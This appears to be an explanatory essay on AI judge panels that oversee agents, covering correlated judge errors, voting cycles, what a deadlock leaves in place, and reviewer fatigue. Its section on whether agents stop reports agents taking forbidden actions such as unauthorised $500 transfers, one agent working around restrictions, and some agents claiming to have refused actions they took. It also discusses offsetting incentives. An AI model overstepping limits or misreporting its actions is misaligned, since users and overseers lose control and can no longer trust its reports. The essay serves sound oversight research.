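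Results also depended on which model had written the query. The largest judge, gpt-oss:120b, had a J above 0.8 on queries by codellama:34b. But codellama:34b had a J of about zero on its own queries, so its approval of them carried almost no information. Ullah and Serwadda recommend a small committee of strong models, tested on output from the model it will check. They did not test majority voting or any other threshold, so their results do not show whether unanimity is better than, say, four votes out of five.

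### Judges that make the same mistakes

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, suggests a rule of thumb for panels of three, treating a unanimous verdict as high confidence, a 2–1 vote as medium and a three-way tie as low. That order is sensible, but unanimity can be weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

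Kohli measured how much the judges' errors overlap by estimating how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Groups of five were worth 1.96 on average, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

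Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven companies was worth only 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

Kohli counted the annotators' most common label as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where people largely agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of paired AI responses with fixed right answers.

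Newer judges show the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One might expect them to make different mistakes from a language model that reasons first. In September and October 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared both with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already graded.

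They took each decision model's most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of texts, and looked at how the three language models had graded the same items:

| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeat its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% (242 of 252) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% (218 of 252) | 47.9% |

The expected figures are high because they account for tendencies such as grading too harshly. They are based on how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and correct grade. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

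Some of these errors may be differences of opinion. In the sets with several human graders, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the graders had disagreed about. But that doesn't make the judges' agreement any more useful, since a unanimous panel gives no warning that people disagree.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Three examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 answers to three questions from a mock Thai bar exam. People and models largely agreed on two of the questions. The official rules for the third didn't specify how to grade an answer that reaches the right conclusion but omits a decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the other examiner gave them 1 or 2.

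Of the 26 AI judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, three scored between the two ranges, and one came close to the stricter examiner's scores without consistently matching them. A panel drawn from these models would rarely have deadlocked, even though the rules did not address the issue and trained examiners were split. This is only one question, but it is the kind of case that should produce a null outcome.

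### Five judges who copy one another

The earlier calculation assumed five judges who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that on some share of cases all five copy their verdict from one source that is right 80% of the time, and on the rest they vote independently. That share equals the correlation between any two judges' errors, so a share of 39% matches Kohli's average correlation.

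If a verdict needs four votes and a perfect reviewer settles every 3–2 split, the results are:

| Cases copied | Null rate | 5–0 votes | 5–0 votes that are wrong | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.6% | 32.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 39% | 15.6% | 59.0% | 13.3% | 8.2% |
| 80% | 5.1% | 86.6% | 18.5% | 16.1% |

As copying increases, the null rate falls by four-fifths and the error rate rises more than twentyfold. A developer who looked only at the null rate would prefer the worst of these panels. That panel escalates few cases because its judges rarely contradict each other, and even with a perfect reviewer it is only slightly more accurate than a single judge.

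Under the model, a 4–1 vote is more trustworthy than a 5–0 vote, because any dissent proves that the judges did not copy. This is too simple, since in Kohli's data the panel was wrong on 36.9% of the pairs that caused any disagreement and 9.1% of the unanimous ones. Difficult cases tend to both divide and mislead judges, so disagreement is still a useful reason to escalate.

Shared errors will still get through, so the developer's known-answer tests should include some unsafe actions that look routine, and the developer should track how often all the judges are wrong together. Kohli estimates that halving the correlation between the nine judges from 0.39 to 0.20 would make them equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Lowering it that far might require models that process information differently from one another, or human judges. Ten human annotators were equivalent to between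 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task, although this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

### When more judges help

Extra judges are useful if they know something that the rest of the panel doesn't. Besides dropping redundant judges, Zhu and colleagues added specialists that their system calls only for certain kinds of case. They tested this routed panel with pools of up to seven judges. Here is the accuracy of the best single judge, a panel that calls every judge, and the routed panel:

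| Task | Best single judge | All judges | Routed panel | Judges called per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| Reasoning in school mathematics | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 |
| Code that may fail hidden tests | 97.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 1.7 |
| Safety of responses to jailbreaks | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena comparisons | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |
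| Difficult mathematics | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |

On LLMBar, calling about half the judges beat calling all seven, and routing also beat the best single judge by about five points. LLMBar has several subsets, including ordinary comparisons and ones designed to mislead a judge, and different judges do well on different subsets. On the Chatbot Arena comparisons, no second judge added enough to be worth calling, so the routed panel was just the best single judge. Calling every judge gave the highest accuracy only on difficult mathematics.

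How a developer combines the votes also matters. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model to weigh all seven judges' outputs on LLMBar, its squared error was 0.180, compared with 0.188 for the routed panel, which used about half as many calls, and 0.212 for the ordinary seven-judge panel. So the extra judges' outputs contained useful information that the ordinary panel's simpler method of combining them lost.

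Learned weights have limits when judges' errors overlap heavily. Kohli weighted judges by their measured accuracy, which raised the nine-judge panel's accuracy by only 0.2 points. Removing a judge improved the panel in six of nine cases.

For an oversight panel, routing could mean calling a judge with access to backup records only when an agent wants to delete something. The system must recognise the type of case before it calls that judge. Zhu and colleagues allow routing by signals such as the source of the data, a software test or an earlier disagreement, but not by the correct label, which nobody would have for a new case.

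### How often votes over three options form a cycle

A panel that chooses among several options can also deadlock in a cycle, as the three judges did over deleting, archiving or keeping the database. Three judges who each rank three options can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible sets of ballots. Twelve of them form a cycle, because there are two cyclic patterns and six ways to assign each pattern's three rankings to the judges. If the judges rank the options at random, the chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or 5.6%.

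With more options, it becomes harder for any of them to beat all the others:

| Options | Chance that three random ballots have no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 16.0% |
| 10 | 32.4% |

Adding judges makes less difference. With three options, the chance of a cycle is 6.9% for five judges and approaches 8.8% as more are added, keeping the number odd.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of options grows. For three voters, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of options, so when there are many options, quadrupling their number roughly halves the chance. The result also holds in some cases where certain rankings are more likely than others. A developer who asks a few reward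 models to rank dozens of responses can't count on one response beating all the rest, unless the models tend to rank responses similarly.

Preferences over AI outputs usually have a lot in common. But most measurements concern a different kind of cycle, in which a single judge compares options two at a time and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge that flipped a coin for each comparison would do this 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible results are cyclic. These measurements should therefore be compared with 25%, not 5.6%.

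*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older judges on responses from sets of three chatbots. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) looked at long answers to questions. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had Jev compare every pair among 80 responses from a political science study.

| Judge | Comparisons of three that form a cycle | Study |
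|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Jev | 0.8% | *JEV versus LLMs* |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than random choice. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles least often when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality and most often when they were about equally good, which means that many of its cycles were between options it could hardly tell apart. Jev's answers were also unstable mainly when its confidence was low. Swapping the order of two responses changed its choice in 37% of the cases where it gave that choice a probability below 0.5, and in none of the 12,103 cases where the probability was above 0.95.

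Repeating the question would not remove every inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether models have a single ranking obscured by random noise, and rejected this for every model and dataset examined. Its standard was stricter than the absence of cycles. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as strongly as it holds either of the first two preferences. Jev met this standard in 80% of cases tested, although it preferred A to C in 98%.

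Having few cycles suggests that a judge is reliable but doesn't prove it. In *Who can we trust?* (2026), the judges that a statistical model rated as more reliable also tended to have fewer cycles, with a correlation of 0.90. However, in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues found that consistency within one run is different from stability across runs. They had three models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. The Llama model had the fewest cycles, but the Qwen model gave the most similar rankings across repeated runs. They also point out that counting cycles cannot expose a perfectly consistent bias. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer response would never produce a cycle.

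A panel can form a majority cycle even if each judge is consistent. Xu and colleagues compared 20 chatbots by averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions in their test, which is a little like a vote in which each instruction is a voter. They found no cycles among the 1,140 possible sets of three chatbots, whereas a large number of random voters would have produced about 100.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) instead treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as the voters, and found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 academic subjects. This overstates how common cycles are, because the search covered every set of three measures and many sets of models, and one cycle was enough for a subject to count. Still, speed and accuracy often favour different models, while most instructions favour the same good models. A panel whose judges all apply one standard of safety should therefore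 rarely form a cycle. A panel with one judge for safety, one for cost and one for speed is more likely to, and if it does, someone has to decide which of the three matters most.

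## Whether the null outcome is safe, and whom it favours

A null outcome is only as safe as what happens to the case when the panel returns no verdict. If five judges deadlock over deleting a database, the database stays and the company can still delete it later. But a deadlock over blocking a phishing email may let the email through.

Suppose a verdict needs four votes either way, the panel splits 3–2, and nothing changes until somebody steps in:

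| Question before the panel | What a null leaves in place | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release a new model? | an unreleased model | users wait for something useful |
| Filter this response? | an unfiltered response | a user gets dangerous instructions |
| Shut down a server that may be under attack? | a running server | an attacker gets more time |
| Let an agent take the next step of a long task? | a half-finished task | the system stops working properly |

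The first null is cautious because a company can release a model later but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The second null is reckless only because of how the developer phrased the question. If the question were "Send this response unfiltered?", judges with the same opinions would still deadlock, but the user would not get the response. Adding a null outcome can make a panel cautious only if the developer also decides, for each kind of case, what happens without a verdict.

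### Doing nothing as a baseline

Researchers who study side effects have looked closely at what "doing nothing" means. An agent sent to fetch a box might break a vase on the way, because nobody told it to avoid vases. To discourage this, researchers penalise the agent for moving the world away from some baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three baselines, and each corresponds to a different null outcome for a panel:

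| Baseline | State for comparison at time *t* | Equivalent null |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the state *s*₀ when the agent began | put everything back as it was |
| Inaction | the state at *t* if the agent had done nothing since *s*₀ | undo whatever the agent has changed |
| Stepwise inaction | the state at *t* if the agent had done nothing since the previous state, *s*ₜ₋₁ | stop now and leave earlier steps alone |

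When an agent is halfway through a task, stopping can have very different results from restoring the starting state or from never having started. Suppose an agent starts moving a shop's order database to a new server at noon. By one o'clock it has directed new orders to the new server, which has received 40. The panel then deadlocks over the next step, connecting the warehouse to the new server. If the agent stops there, the warehouse never receives the 40 orders. Restoring the noon state deletes them. To put them where they would be if it had never started, the agent has to copy them to the old server, which is another risky step that the panel may need to judge.

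Each baseline has a known fault. A starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for any change, including changes other people make, so the agent has a reason to interfere with them.

The inaction baseline can also do harm in another way. In one of the 2018 paper's test environments, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes a more general version, in which an agent that has already had a large impact should reverse it as far as possible, regardless of the harm this may cause.

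The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back. However, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that this baseline discourages all offsetting, some of which is desirable because it can prevent delayed side effects. If an agent has turned off a database's backups to move the database, and the panel then deadlocks over the move, somebody should still turn the backups on again, but a null outcome that means "stop now" would leave them off.

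*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that neither inaction baseline is always a safe policy. An agent driving a car, for example, cannot make the car safe by letting go of the wheel. The paper also argues that both baselines can push an agent towards doing nothing in environments with nonlinear dynamics, where a small action may have large consequences later.

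A developer can avoid some of these problems by having the panel vote on the whole task before the first step, when stopping is usually harmless. But some faults appear only after work begins. The developer therefore also needs to plan how to stop safely after each step, which may require further action.

### The disagreement point

The choice of null also affects decisions that the panel does reach. In bargaining theory, what each party gets if they fail to agree is the disagreement point. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties with benefits *u*₁ and *u*₂, and disagreement benefits *d*₁ and *d*₂, should choose the available outcome that maximises

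(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

Nash proved that this is the only solution with four properties. No other available outcome is one that both parties would prefer, it treats the parties alike when their positions are alike, it does not depend on the units in which each measures benefit, and it stays the same if the parties lose options they would not have chosen.

Suppose a company's safety team and product team must agree on how long to test a model, from 0 to 10 weeks. The safety team gets a point for each week of testing and the product team gets a point for each week saved, so they always divide ten points between them. If they would get *s* and *p* points respectively without an agreement, Nash's solution is (10 + *s* − *p*)/2 weeks of testing:

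| If the teams cannot agree | Safety team gets | Product team gets | Testing they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company holds the model back | 6 | 0 | 8 weeks |
| An outside reviewer decides, after a delay | 4 | 4 | 5 weeks |
| The company releases the model on schedule | 0 | 6 | 2 weeks |

The teams have the same preferences in every row and always reach an agreement, but the null outcome still changed the length of testing from two weeks to eight. Someone who checked the records might conclude that it had no effect, because they would find a null rate of zero.

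AI judges that vote once and separately do not bargain, so the example applies more to the people who design the panel and decide what goes before it. But a judge still has to compare a proposal with the null outcome, and a sensible panel will accept a worse plan when the null is worse. Suppose an agent wants to free up disk space by deleting old logs, and the judges value that at −5 because they might need the logs. They should vote against the plan if the null leaves a working server, worth 0, but for it if the null leaves a server that will crash within the hour, worth −20.

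A member who does well without an agreement loses little by refusing one. Under a unanimity rule of the kind the oligarchy theorems lead to, a single faulty member can block every decision, which benefits whoever prefers the null outcome.

### Four votes out of six

The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has worked with a null outcome for half a century. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)*, the commission has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs at least four votes to approve enforcement. When it deadlocks on a complaint, it usually then closes the file, so the null outcome favours the person or group accused.

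A null outcome can change the status quo. In one case, a deadlock led the commission to reject a settlement that the accused had already signed. In another, the commission had to refund a penalty that a campaign had already paid.

Deadlocks used to be rare. Holman and Winchester, in *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, published by the advocacy group Public Citizen, count the votes on enforcement in each year from 2003 to 2019:

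| Year | Split votes | All enforcement votes | Share split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 9 | 1,036 | 0.9% |
| 2008 | 14 | 140 | 10.0% |
| 2013 | 46 | 204 | 22.5% |
| 2016 | 95 | 364 | 26.1% |
| 2019 | 132 | 386 | 34.2% |

Part of the increase comes from a fall in total votes, but the number of splits also rose. The figures are for votes rather than cases, and one case can involve many votes.

The Congressional Research Service found deadlocks in 24 of the 183 full enforcement cases that closed between July 2008 and June 2009, or 13%. The figure was 6% when simpler matters such as late filings were included.

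Later figures show how much the rate depends on the definition. Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, in *Supplemental Responses*, to a congressional committee, give data on 451 closed cases that the commission discussed in private session between April 2019 and April 2023. The three were Republican commissioners, and they argued that the figures overstated division because they left out 168 cases that members had settled without such a discussion:

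| Meaning of "deadlocked" | Discussed cases only | With the other 168 cases |
|---|---|---|
| At least one vote split | 64% | 47% |
| Every vote split, except a vote to close the file | 14% | 10% |

Cooksey and colleagues also objected to the measure in the first row, because a commissioner may propose something that is sure to fail just to put a first preference on record before the commission agrees on something else. The rate in the second row is closer to a true null rate, and it fell from 24% in the last nine months of 2019 to 13% in 2022.

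Even a modest null rate can matter if the nulls fall on the most useful decisions. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Responses to Questions from the Minority Members* (2025), the commission's lawyers recommended an investigation in 45 of the cases that closed in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, and the commissioners approved 10. The lawyers recommended settlement talks in 77, and the commissioners approved 56. Some of the proposals that failed were rejected by a majority rather than by a tie. An investigation would help the commission find out whether a doubtful complaint was justified. If the members split on whether to investigate, they don't learn facts that might have led them to agree, so this kind of null does little for deliberation.

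### Whom the commission's deadlocks favour

In the Congressional Research Service's data, Federal Election Commission (FEC) members split along party lines in every deadlock, and in every deadlocked enforcement case the Democrats wanted to go further than the Republicans did. The two sides had equal numbers, but the side that wanted less enforcement got its way each time. A 2022 appeals-court opinion in *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC* uses the term "controlling commissioners" in discussing decisions not to enforce, and concludes that courts cannot review the commission's discretion to make them. Members who block a case control the result because the null outcome, no enforcement, is the one they want.

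That is not the same as favouring one party's politicians. Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the commission, and David Keating defend the four-vote rule in the Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?*. They argue that most ties come from disagreement about what the law means, and that Republican commissioners have often voted to let Democrats off while the Democratic commissioners voted to pursue them. In their view, the rule mainly prevents a president's party from using the commission against its opponents. They also say deadlocks are typically under 5% of substantive votes, which is hard to reconcile with Holman and Winchester's figures, in which at least 10% of enforcement votes split every year from 2008 to 2019.

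Smith and Keating accuse two critics of the rule, Trevor Potter and Adav Noti, of hypocrisy. Potter and Noti had spent years asking for a commission with an odd number of members, which would deadlock less. In 2025, after departures left too few commissioners to act, they urged Congress to leave the seats empty because they feared President Trump would use a working commission as a weapon. Smith and Keating reply that Trump could not get a fourth vote, since no party may hold more than three seats.

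They may be right about the fourth vote, but Potter and Noti's change of mind is not necessarily inconsistent. A person can prefer a fair regulator to no regulator, and no regulator to an unfair one. Whether the null outcome looks safe depends on who would otherwise decide, and that can change while the voting rule stays the same.

Whom the null outcome favours also depends on the question. The voting threshold helps people accused of breaking the law, but it can hurt those who ask the commission whether a planned activity is legal. People who follow a favourable answer are protected from enforcement, and a null outcome leaves a cautious campaign without that protection. Holman and Winchester found that 21.5% of votes on these requests split between 2003 and 2019.

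### When too few members are left

The commission has now gone without a quorum for longer than ever before. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, Broussard (2026) wrote that it would ideally have six members, "but we'll take four". By October it had two, CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that hundreds of people and groups have cases waiting after 19 months, and that dozens of the complaints are likely to be dismissed. Nobody has voted on these cases, but the people accused in them stand to benefit just as they would from a tie.

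An AI panel could have the same problem if some of its judges go offline while the threshold stays at four votes. With independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, the null rate would be:

| Judges who vote | Null rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 25.6% |
| 4 | 58.9% |
| 3 | 100% |

If a null outcome stops the agent, the developer will soon notice. If it lets the action through, the panel could stop protecting against harmful actions without anyone noticing, so the developer should treat a missing judge as a fault to fix, not as an ordinary disagreement.

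### Two people to confirm a match

The EU's AI Act contains a narrower rule of the same kind for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Under Article 14(5), as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If they disagree, the organisation may not act against the person on the basis of that identification.

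The rule is not yet in force. The requirements for this group of high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 8 July 2026) amended the Act, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the date as 2 December 2027.

The law's recital on human oversight, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the rule by the serious consequences that an incorrect match can have for a person. This is a better reason for a null outcome than disagreement alone, because the lawmakers identified the error they feared most and made inaction the default to avoid it.

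Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring two checkers to confirm a match would let through only 1% of false matches, but it would also reject 19% of true ones. That is a good trade if a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest, but a worse one if the system is searching for a missing child.

In practice the checkers may make the same mistakes, because the recital allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas a wrong match could deprive someone of their freedom.

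Article 14 also requires that, where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". This wording fits the finding from the research on baselines that stopping is not automatically safe.

### Whether agents stop

A null outcome is also useless if the agent carries on anyway. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can tell when they should not act. It used 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments with working tools. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task, while the other has a single change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, two contradictory records or a tool that fails.

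To pass a pair, an agent must act in the first version and either refuse or ask for clarification in the second. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses, and choosing at random cannot score more than 25% on average. Seventeen models took the test:

| Model | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
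| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Newer models may do better, but greater ability does not guarantee it. Models that could complete a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain on its twin. Successive Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families improved at acting and got worse at abstaining. The models were also no more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of those tasks and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

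Liu and colleagues sorted the results of the should-abstain tasks by what the agents did and what they told the user:

| Critical action | Message to the user | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| not taken | refuses or asks | 59.9% |
| not taken | does not mention stopping | 17.8% |
| taken | does not mention stopping | 19.7% |
| taken | claims to have refused | 2.6% |

Tasks that only asked for information involved no critical action, so the message alone decided the result. A silent stop does no direct damage, but nobody knows the case needs attention. The outcome in the last row is the rarest. It is also the most dangerous, because the user believes nothing has happened.

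In tasks where the problem came to light partway through, 74% of the agents that failed to abstain had already seen it in a tool's output. The cases closest to a panel without a verdict were those in which a verification tool was missing. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged this but still made unauthorised transfers of $500. Anthropic reported a similar tendency outside this benchmark in October 2026, finding that Claude had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

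These agents had to recognise the problem themselves, which is harder than obeying an explicit message that the panel has not approved an action. A developer can also set up the software that runs the agent's tools to block a database deletion until it receives an approval, so that a null outcome prevents the deletion whatever the agent decides.

Blocking a single command does not help if the harm came earlier. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a user wanted to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. If a panel had approved the cancellation and then deadlocked over the new booking, the user would have been left without a flight. To prevent this, the panel would have had to consider both steps before the agent took the first one.

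## What escalation to humans costs when deadlock is frequent

A panel that considers a cancellation and a new booking together can protect the user's flight, but if it deadlocks, the user has to wait for a person. One case may take that person only a few minutes, but a lot of cases become a problem.

If a company's panels made a million decisions a day with the 25.6% null rate of the earlier panel of five independent judges, 256,000 cases a day would go to people. At three minutes per case, reviewing them would take 12,800 hours a day, or 1,600 eight-hour shifts.

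| Null rate | Cases for people each day | Hours of review | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.6% | 256,000 | 12,800 | 1,600 |
| 5.4% | 54,000 | 2,700 | 338 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | 6 |

The 5.4% figure applies when 2% of actions are unsafe and the panel escalates only 3–2 votes to block. In three minutes, a reviewer can look up when someone last used a database, but probably can't find the owner and ask.

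### Why delays grow faster than the null rate

Suppose a panel makes 1,000 decisions an hour and its reviewers can clear 100 cases an hour. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, review times vary at random, and the reviewers work as a team on one case at a time. If *a* cases arrive per hour and the team can clear *c*, the mean time from escalation to decision is 1/(*c* − *a*) hours.

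| Null rate | Cases arriving per hour | Mean time to a decision | Mean number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 1.2 minutes | 1 |
| 8% | 80 | 3 minutes | 4 |
| 9% | 90 | 6 minutes | 9 |
| 9.9% | 99 | 1 hour | 99 |
| 10% or more | 100 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

When the null rate rises by a tenth, from 9% to 9.9%, the delay increases tenfold. Reviewers can't use idle time from quiet periods to handle cases that arrive later, so they need spare capacity to catch up after busy ones. At a null rate of 25.6%, the backlog grows by 156 cases an hour and reaches 1,248 after an eight-hour shift, which is more than twelve hours of work.

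Real splits may also arrive in clusters. If an update makes agents start asking for a new kind of permission, the judges could split on all of those requests in the same hour. Ullah and Serwadda, whose unanimous juries send every rejected query to a person, warn that review queues cause delays and that switching between tasks makes reviewers' work worse.

### How well people review under load

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster than people can check them. Reviewers pay less attention as the requests repeat, and eventually approve them by reflex.

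Some of the best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most commands are safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do object to some kinds of request.

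To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It also showed the same commands to the automated classifier that can approve or block actions in the user's place:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

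The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 89%. If the testers had checked everything the classifier allowed, they would have caught only six more. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Someone who takes three minutes per case reaches 50 cases in two and a half hours.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not protecting their own code. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

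Doctors have long faced a similar problem with alerts from medical software. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49–96% of the alerts they saw. Many overrides are justified, but a clinician who ignores an important alert can harm a patient.

Ancker and colleagues looked for the cause in the records of 112 clinicians. For each extra reminder per patient visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. This comparison between clinicians was not an experiment, but it suggests that a developer should cut pointless and repeated escalations before hiring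 more reviewers.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, makes matters worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort.

The evidence is mixed. Of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Evidence on time pressure is also mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists. An engineer who checks a request to delete their own team's database may well do better than Anthropic's testers did.

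### Supervising an agent's work

Even an attentive reviewer can miss an error in work that looks correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes had a defect that the checks did not reveal. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and remained confident in the code. In earlier interviews, one user described how this habit develops: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

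Showing people more of the agent's work may not solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In the first, people working with the agent got the cost of aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve attempts. The researchers then designed an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

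*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Working with a simulated human as an equal partner raised agents' success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points. On 35 tasks that needed authorisation, it raised the safety rate by 26.9 points. But the simulated humans, played by GPT-4.1, never get tired and often hold information the agent lacks. More involvement did not always help, either. When the simulated user volunteered information early, the agent solved 27 tasks it had previously failed but failed 13 it had previously solved.

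These results are a good argument for asking a person who knows something the panel doesn't, such as whether the sales team still uses a database. We can infer much less from them about a reviewer who sees the same evidence as the judges.

### When the reviewer is worse than a default

The usual break-even rule for escalation depends on the reviewer's accuracy. Take the earlier 3–2 vote to block, with a 7.5% chance that the action is unsafe and the same costs (100 for allowing an unsafe action, 2 for blocking a safe one and 1 for a review). If the reviewer approves every safe action and catches some share of the unsafe ones, the expected losses are:

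| Response to the split | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Ask a reviewer who catches every unsafe action | 1.0 |
| Block without asking | 1.8 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches half | 4.8 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | 7.5 |
| Allow without asking | 7.5 |

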